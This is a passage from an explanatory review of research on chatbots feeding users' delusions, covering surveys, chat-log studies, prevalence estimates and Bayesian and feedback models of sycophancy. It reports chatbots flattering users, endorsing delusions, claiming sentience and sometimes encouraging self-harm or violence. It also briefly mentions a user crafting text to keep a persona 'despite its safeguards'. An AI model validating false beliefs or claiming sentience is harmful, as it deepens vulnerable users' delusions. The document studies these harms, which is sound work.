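| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Relatives see a person withdraw but seldom read the chat, and users may not recognise their own delusions. Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may be reporting more severe or conspicuous cases. The wording of the forms may also have affected the answers. The form for relatives included direct questions about whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had described the AI as conscious or alive, and such questions tend to produce more reports of the things they mention.

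The median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the 64 accounts that reported it, and users wrote 59 of those accounts. Morrin and colleagues suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use, but the 12-month median does not show how long the beliefs took to form. Brooks, for example, had long used ChatGPT for everyday questions before his theory developed in less than three weeks. Symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the 84 accounts that gave a duration.

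Thirty-nine accounts mentioned a hospital admission, 31 mentioned a lost job, and relatives or friends described four deaths by suicide. Nobody verified these accounts. They are good evidence of the kinds of harm that people attribute to chatbots, but not of how often chatbots cause such harm.

### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the only published estimate for a whole population of users. In a given week, around 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but gives no new prevalence estimate. *An Echo Chamber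 of One*, from August 2026, still cites the 0.07% figure.

OpenAI's figure covers possible signs of illness, whatever their cause. Among 800 million people, many will have a psychotic illness unrelated to ChatGPT, and some will use it while ill. *An Echo Chamber of One* also points out that the figure does not show whether the people it covers had psychosis or AI-associated delusions. It may omit some people who had only a delusion, since OpenAI treats "isolated delusions" as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania. The company warns that its detection method produces false positives and that its estimates may change materially as the method develops.

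The hospital rate of 0.013% is hard to compare with OpenAI's figures, although Bergson and colleagues write that it "converges" with them. OpenAI's share of ChatGPT users is five times as large, at 0.07%, and covers a single week. The hospital rate covers more than three years and counts only patients whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to worsen. Even an exact match would be weak evidence that the figures agree. The 38 Danish patients with any kind of possible harm also make up 0.07% of those treated, but only by coincidence.

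### Starting a delusion or worsening one

The Vanderbilt records and the support group's reports seem to contradict each other about how chatbots affect people. At Vanderbilt, amplifiers outnumbered catalysts by six to one. In the support group's 185 reports, 83 people (44.9%) had a suspected first mental illness, and only 21 had an earlier one that got worse.

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources include different groups of people. Nearly all the Vanderbilt patients had a psychiatric history. Of the 28, 24 had a record of outpatient treatment and 25 had a record of psychiatric medication. A support group's website is more likely to attract families who had not expected the illness.

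Relatives were almost twice as likely as users to describe a first illness, but their form did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Of the users writing about themselves, 55% reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8% reported a psychotic disorder. The coders often disagreed about whether an account described a first illness (kappa = 0.35), which makes the 44.9% figure one of the least reliable in the collection. That figure also covers any new mental illness, not just delusions.

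Differences in definition account for more of the gap. Bergson and colleagues called a chatbot a catalyst only if it set off symptoms in someone "previously healthy". Augustin and colleagues summarise the original category as new (*de novo*) psychotic symptoms. A person can have a first psychotic episode after years of depression, and at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients at Vanderbilt had a history of psychiatric medication, since only three of all 28 patients had none. Ms A, who had depression and anxiety but had never been psychotic, would not count as a catalyst case under the Vanderbilt definition, even though her delusions were new. If the definition required only that a patient had never been psychotic before, as many as 17 of the 28 could qualify instead of three.

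They would still only be candidates, because psychosis often develops gradually, and by the time a patient reaches hospital, a doctor may be unable to tell whether the odd ideas or the long conversations came first. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors to produce delusional thinking. Both sets of data fit that proposal, but they also fit a simpler one, in which people who are becoming ill talk to chatbots a great deal and would have become ill anyway.

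### Why so many cases began in 2025

Of the 86 support-group reports that gave a date for the start of the harm, most gave one between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, excessively sycophantic. In the same month, ChatGPT gained cross-chat memory, which let it draw on a user's earlier conversations. Both changes could plausibly help a false belief grow, but many other things changed around the same time.

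OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, so that version alone cannot account for six months of cases. GPT-4o remained in use, and its other versions may also have been too agreeable. Cross-chat memory also remained available, and if it were the main cause, cases should have stayed frequent after September. This can't be tested with these reports, because the form closed in early February 2026. People often described symptoms that had already lasted for months, so many whose trouble began in late 2025 would not have submitted a report by then.

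The form's opening date may also have contributed to the peak. It went online in August 2025, after newspapers had begun running detailed stories about chatbots and delusions. Someone whose crisis had begun that spring could recognise it in a news story, search for help and find the form, while someone who had a similar crisis in 2023 might already have recovered or never have connected it with a chatbot. Growth in the number of users would also add cases, even if the risk to each user stayed the same.

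The Vanderbilt dates raise a similar problem over a longer period. Twenty-four of the 28 cases entered the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, a year before the flattering update. The months after that release make up about 57% of the period searched, so we would expect about 16 cases in them if the rate had been steady. Growing use of chatbots and greater awareness among staff could explain the excess. The notes mentioned ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and some of the later patients may have used GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model by October 2025. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which model each person used before the symptoms began and whether its memory was on at the time.

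## What the chat logs show

Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote and who raised an idea first, which hospital notes and support-group forms do not. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. This group overlaps with the cases and reports described earlier.

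The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Two users account for 48% of the messages, and five others supplied one conversation each.

Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. In the five cases told by reporters and doctors, the user usually supplied the subject, but in some of these logs the user didn't. After a chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot came up with a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together. A third began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

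Some users also worked hard to carry the belief from one session to the next. They devised rituals and coded messages to bring back "their" chatbot and check that it was the same one. One user asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into many new conversations, revising it along the way. The chatbot told this user that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

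### What the messages contained

Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, each describing one thing a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot has feelings. An LLM judge, a language model that labels messages according to written instructions, applied the codes to the logs. It labeled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic and more than 45% of all messages as showing signs of delusion. "Signs of delusion" is a broad category that includes mystical talk of "awakening" and chatbots overstating their abilities, as well as outright endorsement of impossible ideas.

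The table gives the rates for some individual codes, averaged across users so that the heaviest users don't dominate. The last column shows how well the judge agreed with human raters on a sample of 20 messages for each code.

| Content of the message | Written by | Share of that side's messages | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 0.24 |
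| Summarises what the user said | Chatbot | 36.3% | 0.36 |
| Endorses a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 0.49 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 0.89 |
| Claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | User | 20.6% | 0.42 |
| Endorses a delusion | User | 15.5% | 0.40 |

Across all the codes, the human raters agreed with one another moderately well (kappa = 0.613), and the judge agreed with their majority view almost as well (0.566). But the judge's errors were mostly false matches. In a random sample of 280 messages, it found a match in 49 and the human majority found one in 25, so many of the rates are probably too high. The rate for grand significance is especially doubtful, because the raters confirmed only four of the 13 messages the judge flagged for it in the sample. They confirmed 13 of the 14 it flagged for chatbots' claims of sentience.

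It is also unclear whether the 70% figure for sycophancy is unusual, because nobody has applied the same codes to ordinary users' logs. Moore and colleagues counted summaries of the user's words as sycophancy, although good listeners summarise too, and many chatbots praise users who ask for help with a cover letter.

The delusion codes apply to messages that seem sincerely to endorse something impossible or extremely implausible, excluding widely held beliefs such as astrology. They don't separate delusions from mistakes as a clinician would, because a label on one message can't show whether the belief survives evidence. An amateur's announcement of a faster-than-light engine would count even if they dropped the idea the next day. The codes would also leave out a user's fixed belief in a worthless business plan if the plan was plausible.

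The individual cases suggested that chatbots often dismiss users' doubts, but these logs are only weak evidence of that. The judge found chatbots explaining away counterevidence in an average of 2.7% of their messages, and at least five times in 16 of the 19 logs. In one log, a user brought articles and friends' accounts that contradicted the idea of a sentient AI, and the chatbot dismissed them. But the raters agreed about this code no better than chance. The rate is also a share of all the chatbots' messages, most of which had no counterevidence to respond to, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots dismissed the doubts users raised.

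Two researchers manually checked every message in which the judge had found suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After suicidal messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or enabled it in 33.3%. These percentages are based only on the judge's classifications of the replies, and the raters confirmed just three of the ten sample messages that it had flagged as encouraging violence. One of the 19 users, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

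### Longer conversations

For each code, Moore and colleagues compared how long conversations continued after messages that had it and after messages that didn't, at the same relative point in a conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average. They also tended to go on longer after chatbots claimed sentience, overstated their abilities or told users that their ideas had grand significance.

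This comparison can't establish that affection and flattery kept people talking. Halfway through any conversation, the number of messages left is half the total, so comparing messages at the same relative point comes close to testing whether romantic messages occur in longer conversations. They do, but a long conversation also gives an attachment time to form, and a user who is already attached will stay longer whatever the chatbot writes. Moore and colleagues accept that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

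After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual odds. The usual odds come from all 19 users, including four who expressed romantic interest in fewer than five messages. Part of the increase therefore reflects which users were having romantic conversations at all, rather than how a chatbot responds to a given message.

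### A model of who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* fits a statistical model to 390,447 messages from the same 19 users' chats to separate the chatbots' contributions from the users'. For each message, the model uses only whether the judge labelled it as endorsing a delusion. The judge gave that label to 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users'.

Influence can run along four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user's earlier messages to their later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. Each pathway has a running total, *z*, which starts at zero in every conversation. A delusional message adds 1 to the totals for the two pathways that begin with its writer. Each total then shrinks by a fixed proportion every time the person or chatbot at the receiving end takes a turn:

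*z*(new) = e^(−λ) × (*z*(old) + *u*)

Here *u* is the number of new delusional messages on that pathway, and λ is the rate at which the influence decays. Its half-life, the number of turns it takes to fall by half, is ln 2 ÷ λ.

The totals then feed into a prediction. For a user's next message, it is:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁ × *z*(chatbot to user) + β₂ × *z*(user to self)

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The starting level, α, applies when no recent message has been delusional, and each coefficient β sets how strongly its pathway counts. The prediction for the chatbot's next message has the same form. The researchers let α and β vary from person to person and estimated these averages:

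| Pathway | Coefficient (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average influence on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The coefficient of 5.68 overstates the user's immediate effect on the chatbot, because one round of decay applies before the next reply. A single delusional message from the user therefore adds 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or about 1.25, to the log-odds that the reply is delusional. With average values, the chance of a delusional reply rises from about 7% to 21%. A single delusional message from the chatbot adds 1.25 × e^(−0.86), or about 0.53, to the log-odds for the user's next message, and the chance that it is delusional rises from about 5% to 8%.

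The user's influence starts higher and fades faster, so at some point the chatbot's overtakes it. After *n* turns, the two are equal when:

5.68 × e^(−1.51*n*) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86*n*)

The two influences are equal at *n* = ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3 turns. At the second turn the user's message still has slightly more influence (0.28 against 0.22), and by the third the chatbot's has more (0.09 against 0.06). *The Dynamics of Delusion* correctly describes the chatbot's influence on people as longer-lasting, but a single message from either side has little direct effect on the other after three turns.

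### Why the chatbot influenced itself most

Each side's messages have a lasting influence on its own later messages. A delusional message from the chatbot makes its next message more likely to be delusional, and this effect takes two and a half turns to halve. If the next message is also delusional, its effect adds to what remains of the first. With average values and no delusional messages from the user, the chance that the chatbot's next message is delusional is about 17% after one delusional message of its own and 60% after five in a row.

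The user's influence on their own later messages has almost the same strength and half-life as the chatbot's influence on itself, but its average is only about a third as large. This is mostly because users sent delusional messages less often (15.3% of their messages, compared with 28.6% of the chatbots'). Summed over all later turns, one delusional chatbot message adds about 4.0 to the log-odds that the chatbot's later messages are delusional, and one delusional user message adds about 3.0 to the log-odds for the user's. Multiplying these totals by the share of each side's messages that were delusional gives 1.15 for chatbots and 0.46 for users, close to the averages of 1.09 and 0.39 in the table. The chatbot's influence on itself was also high for long stretches. It multiplied the odds of a delusional message by more than seven for about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, while the user's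 influence on themselves did so for 2.8% of the users' messages.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* argues that public discussion has concentrated on sycophancy, meaning the influence between user and chatbot, although a chatbot's consistency with itself did more to sustain delusional talk. The paper compares the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the user has pushed it. This fits the way a language model works, since its earlier replies are part of the context for its next one. If the paper is right, a chatbot that stops flattering its user could still keep repeating what it wrote earlier.

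Sycophancy and self-consistency are hard to separate in practice, though. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's theory because the user likes agreement, then agrees ten more times for the same reason. In the model, much of that run would appear as the chatbot's influence on itself. The same would happen with anything else that stayed constant during a conversation, such as a role-play the user had set up or an instruction saved in the settings. The labelling may add to the effect, because the judge was given the three preceding messages along with each message it labelled. It was instructed to use them only to clarify meaning, but they may still have made neighbouring labels more alike than the messages were.

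The model also resets all four totals to zero when a new conversation begins. Even if a user ends one conversation convinced of a false belief, the model carries over only their personal starting level, which stays the same across all their conversations. The half-lives therefore describe how delusional talk persists within a session and can't be used to work out how long a person goes on believing something. If a belief grew over weeks, much of that growth would have to happen between conversations, which the model doesn't cover.

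### The test against a one-way account

To test whether chatbots were only echoing ideas that would have developed anyway, the researchers removed the pathway from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. In this one-way version, only a user's own earlier messages could predict their later ones. This version fitted the data significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, p < 0.001), so knowing what the chatbot had recently written improved the prediction of what the user would write next.

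Economists call this kind of evidence Granger causality, and it is weaker than the name suggests. It shows that one series of events helps predict another, even after accounting for the second series' own past, but something else may still cause both. Ms A, for example, began by asking whether her dead brother had left an AI version of himself. Because she was asking rather than claiming, a judge might well not label her message as delusional. If the chatbot then claims that her brother can be reached and she agrees, its message will appear to predict her belief, even if she already half believed it out of hope.

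The significance test doesn't measure the size of the effect, because with about 181,000 user messages, even a slight improvement in prediction would be significant. The estimated coefficients are more informative and suggest a modest direct effect. With average values, five delusional chatbot messages in a row would raise a user's chance of writing a first delusional message from 5% to about 11%. That could still matter, because once a user has written one such message, their later messages are more likely to be delusional.

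*The Dynamics of Delusion* acknowledges several limits. The strongest test would vary a chatbot's replies experimentally, but deliberately provoking long delusional episodes would be unethical. The paper's model includes only endorsements of delusions, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a refusal or correction. The labels record what a message contains, and the user might hold the belief more or less firmly than the words suggest. Neither study of these logs measured whether users grew more confident in their beliefs, which is what "delusional spiral" means.

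Labeling errors also matter, because the model treats every label as correct. Human raters agreed with the judge on about two-thirds of the user messages it marked as delusional in the validation sample. The sample contained only 20 messages for that code, so this error rate is uncertain.

The 19 users all believed that a chatbot had harmed them and were willing to share their logs, so they are a poor guide to people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. GPT-4o accounts for 81% of the messages for which the model is known, and the logs contain too few GPT-5 messages to compare the two models. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The rates may therefore differ for newer models.

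### Ordinary conversations with Claude

Selected logs can't show how common such conversations are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) addressed that question in *Who's in Charge?*, using a sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, so they had access to data that outsiders don't have, but the company was also studying its own product.

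To protect privacy, the team used language models to read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger one rated the rest on several scales, including "reality distortion potential", the potential of a conversation to give the user false beliefs. The possible ratings on this scale are none, mild, moderate and severe. A severe rating means that the assistant confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information.

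The larger model rated 0.076% of conversations as severe, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, a number Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would be 76,000. In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, the model also flagged signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Some of these conversations were rated only moderate. Sharma and colleagues consider their estimates of actual harm a lower bound, since a person can act on a false belief without telling the assistant.

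Neither percentage measures how often users and AI assistants build false beliefs together. An invented fact can receive a severe rating even if the user contributed nothing to it. Each conversation is also counted separately, so someone who returned to the same theory every day for a week would appear as seven unrelated conversations. The 0.076% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.07%, which is a share of weekly users rather than of conversations. For similar reasons, dividing the rates in the 19 users' logs by the rate in Claude's traffic wouldn't show how much more delusional those users were.

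The accuracy of the ratings is hard to judge. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, that could include conversations the model rated severe and a person rated moderate. The distinction between moderate and severe matters most for a count of rare severe cases.

Even so, the conversations resemble the published cases, including those that involved another company's product. Sharma and colleagues grouped conversations rated moderate or severe and had a model summarise each group without quoting anyone directly. In one group, users who suspected they were under surveillance asked questions like "am I crazy?", and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, users claimed to be prophets or gods, and Claude's replies included "you're not crazy", which ChatGPT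 also told Ms A. The summaries don't give a frequency for that phrase, but they show that it isn't limited to GPT-4o or to people who contact journalists.

In most of these conversations, users looked for confirmation, got it and built on it. The most common way a conversation could distort beliefs was by validating what the user already believed, ahead of giving false precision about things nobody could know. Outright invention was less common, and fewer users tested their ideas against reality than looked for confirmation. In most of the groups, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on. A language model drew these conclusions from model-written summaries, which Sharma and colleagues found during development were not always accurate.

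The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. For instance, a user might describe a partner's behaviour, and Claude might call him "clearly a narcissist". Such a belief isn't bizarre and may even be true, but the assistant has heard only one side of the story and can't know. The shared errors people are most likely to build with an assistant may therefore be about their marriages and workplaces. Hospital records and the logs of the 19 users are unlikely to capture such errors.

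Sharma and colleagues measured changes over time in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The support group's reports of harm cluster in the same months. Since these users were talking to Claude, neither OpenAI's flattering update nor ChatGPT's cross-chat memory can directly explain the increase. Anthropic had released new models at about that time, but the increase took several months, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic errors, people have less reason to give a thumbs down for them, so personal conversations take up more of the sample.

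Conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users rated conversations much less favorably when they had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. This makes sense because, unlike users who regret a message, users who have just accepted a false belief think they have learned something and don't know that anything went wrong. The ratings can't show whether the same users would have liked an honest answer less, because they weren't given one to compare.

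If developers trained a model directly on such ratings, they would risk rewarding it for confirming false beliefs. They often use a preference model instead, a program trained to predict which replies people will favour. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an assistant to validate a doubtful claim or make a personal decision for the user, generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model select among them. The selected replies were neither much better nor much worse than the replies overall. On this test, the preference model didn't push Claude towards such replies as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably push Claude away from them.

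## Theories and formal models of how the belief grows

If two colleagues independently think a plan will work, their agreement is evidence, because either of them could have disagreed. An assistant's agreement is weaker evidence if it depends on what the user has just said. A user who treats it as an independent opinion is partly counting their own opinion twice.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an agreeing reply should count:

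odds after the reply = odds before × P(agrees if the claim is true) ÷ P(agrees if the claim is false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone would endorse a theory if it were true, divided by the probability that they would endorse it if it were false. Suppose an amateur gives his theory about prime numbers a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. A mathematician who endorses 80% of true theories and 10% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 8, so her endorsement should raise the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. An assistant that endorses 90% of true theories and 90% of false ones has a ratio of 1, so its endorsement should leave the amateur's estimate at 20%, however often it is repeated.

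If an assistant endorses 90% of true theories and 80% of false ones, its praise should multiply the odds that a theory is true by only 1.125, while an objection should halve them. Asking again adds little evidence, because the assistant's earlier replies are in its context and affect the later ones. Brooks, for example, asked a chatbot for more than 50 reality checks after it had already praised his theory at length.

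An assistant shouldn't ignore what users tell it, though. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that users supply new information, which a model may weigh as evidence. If someone reports a rash after starting a new drug, for example, a good answer takes the rash into account. But the user already knew about the rash. If the report makes the assistant more confident that the drug is to blame, and the assistant's confidence then makes the user more confident, the user has counted the same evidence twice.

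Replies may also lean towards what the user expects even when nobody directly rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models users who check surprising answers more often than expected ones. These users are less likely to catch errors close to what they already believe, so an AI model does best by shifting its answers towards those beliefs.

### Growing certainty without learning

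Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse what happens when all the new evidence comes from the user's own idea. A user sees some initial data, *d*₀, picks a hypothesis, *h\**, with a probability that matches how plausible the data make it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h\** and give examples from the real world, which over time would lead the user towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot gives examples that would be likely if *h\** were true, and the user takes them for independent evidence and updates as usual.

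Averaged over the hypotheses users might pick and the examples they might get, belief in any hypothesis *h* is the same after a new example, *d*₁, as before it:

E[p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = p(*h* | *d*₀)

The overall chance that the chatbot gives a particular example is the sum of p(*d*₁ | *h\**) × p(*h\** | *d*₀) over all hypotheses *h\**. The same sum is the denominator in the user's update, so the two cancel.

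As a group, then, users learn nothing, but each user keeps getting examples that fit one hypothesis and grows surer of it. If the initial data give the true hypothesis a 20% chance, about a fifth of users will end up certain of the truth and four-fifths certain of something false, and the confirmation will feel the same to both. Even users who aren't biased or careless can end up this way, because their only mistake is to assume that the examples come from the world. Batista and Griffiths went on to test this prediction with people.

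### A chatbot that flatters some of the time

Real chatbots don't always agree, so Chandra and colleagues built a model in which the amount of flattery can vary. It concerns a single yes-or-no fact, about which the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure of a claim asserts it 70% of the time.
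2. The chatbot gathers some facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

At the third step, an impartial chatbot reports one of its facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and in the basic version it may make up what it reports. The chatbot uses the sycophantic strategy in a given round with probability π, the sycophancy rate. A "naive" user assumes that π is zero. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes at least 99% confident of the false answer.

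The naive user can reach 99% confidence from weak evidence alone. Suppose a fact supports a claim with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false. Each confirming reply multiplies the user's odds by 1.5, and each contrary reply divides them by 1.5. If the user starts at even odds and receives 12 more confirming replies than contrary ones, the odds rise to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is a confidence of 99.2%.

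An impartial chatbot would seldom cause this when the claim is false, because only two-fifths of its facts would support the claim. The chance that confirmations ever get 12 ahead of disconfirmations is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. If π is 1 and the chatbot can invent facts, its replies no longer depend on the truth. About half of users would then become certain of the false answer and half of the true one, depending largely on which opinions they happened to voice first. In the simulations, catastrophic spirals became more common as π rose.

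### Two remedies that only partly work

Chandra and colleagues first tried forbidding the chatbot to invent facts, but it could still choose which true facts to report. If it has two facts to choose from, and each has a 2/5 chance of supporting the user's false claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. With five facts, the chance is 92%. A naive user assumes that the chatbot picked the fact at random and gives it full weight. Naive users spiralled less often with this chatbot than with one that could invent facts. They still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when π was only 0.1.

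The second remedy was to warn the user. An "informed" user begins by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then learns about the chatbot and the disputed fact at the same time. If the replies agree with her suspiciously often, she gives them less weight. The warning made spirals much rarer. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but the rate fell once π reached about 0.6, because heavy flattery is easy to spot. With a very sycophantic chatbot, the informed user tends to stay near 50%, so she avoids the false belief but doesn't learn the truth.

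When the researchers combined the remedies, spirals were again less common than among naive users, but the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. Informed users were more vulnerable to the chatbot that told only the truth than to the chatbots that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces of flattery than invented ones.

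Economists study this kind of influence under the name Bayesian persuasion. In the standard example, from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones, so out of 100 defendants it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge knows how the investigation works, correctly concludes that each of the 60 is as likely to be guilty as not, and convicts them all. An investigation that always revealed the truth would have led to 30 convictions.

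The prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief, which remains 30% across all 100 defendants. A similar limit protects the informed user if she understands the chatbot's strategies and her assumptions about π are right on average. Her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer, averaged over all values of π, can't exceed 1 in 99, though some chatbots will mislead her more often than that. Real users may not have this protection, since Dohnány and colleagues cite evidence that people typically underestimate how much chatbots flatter them. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increase in risk can be small, but they quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pointing out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

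### Feedback loops

The users in these models reason perfectly from what they assume about the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues instead start from ordinary human biases, including confirmation bias (giving too much weight to evidence that fits one's existing beliefs) and motivated reasoning (reasoning toward a comforting conclusion). In their account, these biases make the user receptive to the chatbot's agreement, and the user's stronger belief then shapes the chatbot's next reply. *An Echo Chamber of One* contrasts this with a social media feed, where the influence runs mostly one way.

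Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations to show that the loop could work, using copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as both the user and the chatbot. The simulated user always began by saying that their team had not invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. Users started with different levels of paranoia, and each chatbot had one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoid user messages predicted more paranoid chatbot replies (a regression coefficient of 0.45), which in turn predicted more paranoid user messages (0.37).

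This is better evidence about chatbots than about people. A language model played the worried employee, and because it works by continuing text, it may pick up paranoia from the conversation in a way that a person wouldn't. The researchers also told some of the chatbots to be paranoid, although they chose personas that might plausibly emerge in a long conversation. In the statistical model fitted to 19 real users' logs, influence also ran in both directions, but the chatbot's direct effect on the user was modest.

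*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a narrative review, goes further and calls the loop a structural weakness of chatbots, arguing that the next word depends entirely on the recent text. That overstates the case, because the next word also depends on how developers trained the model. Ms A, for example, found GPT-5 much harder to manipulate than the model she used before.

People with psychosis may be especially susceptible. Dohnány and colleagues point to a tendency called "jumping to conclusions", in which people become very confident on little evidence, possibly because they give new information too much weight relative to their existing beliefs. In the earlier calculation, if each confirming reply triples the odds instead of multiplying them by 1.5, a person becomes more than 99% confident after five net confirmations instead of 12.

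### When feedback passes a threshold

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the loop with an equation from physics-style models of feedback. The user's belief, *H*, is the log-odds of the delusional view, so it is positive when the user leans towards that view and negative when they lean towards the objective one. It changes at the rate:

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − *r*₂e^*H* + *r*₁e^(−*H*) − *r*₂ + *r*₁

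Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the user's own tendencies towards the delusional and objective views. The feedback strength, *a*, is the product of how much the assistant echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery, so there is no feedback loop if either is zero.

When the user has no leaning of their own (*r*₁ = *r*₂ = *r*), they drift back to being undecided if *a* is below 2*r*. If *a* is above 2*r*, a slight tilt in either direction grows until the belief settles at a new level. The assistant can therefore entrench a true belief just as easily as a false one.

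In this model, a user is "trapped" if their belief returns to its settled level after a small disturbance, so they can be trapped while still having doubts. With *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 1, and feedback of twice that strength holds the user at about 90% confidence. Holding them at 99% would take feedback nearly 11 times the threshold.

Ghosh and colleagues then add outside evidence, which pushes *H* towards the objective view. Without random fluctuations, and with *r* still at 0.5, dislodging the false belief takes a steady push of about 0.9 when *a* is 2 and about 2.5 when *a* is 3. So a 50% increase in feedback makes the belief nearly three times as hard to dislodge. A weaker push lowers the user's confidence only while the push lasts. These numbers illustrate how the model behaves, but they don't describe real people, because the paper doesn't estimate *a*, *r*₁ or *r*₂ from anyone's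 conversations.

### Stress and vulnerability

A chatbot could also contribute to a delusion by disrupting sleep and reducing contact with other people. Hudon and Stip apply the stress-vulnerability model, which dates from 1977 and holds that psychosis develops when a vulnerable person faces more stress than they can cope with. Vulnerability can come from genes, early trauma or habits of thought. In their account, a chatbot is a source of stress available around the clock. Emotional conversations late at night keep the user aroused and awake, and time with the chatbot replaces time with people who might disagree.

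In these accounts, the chatbot's replies also contribute to the belief's growth. A therapist using cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis builds trust and then uses it to gently question a rigid belief, whereas a chatbot that gains the same trust and only validates the belief reinforces it.

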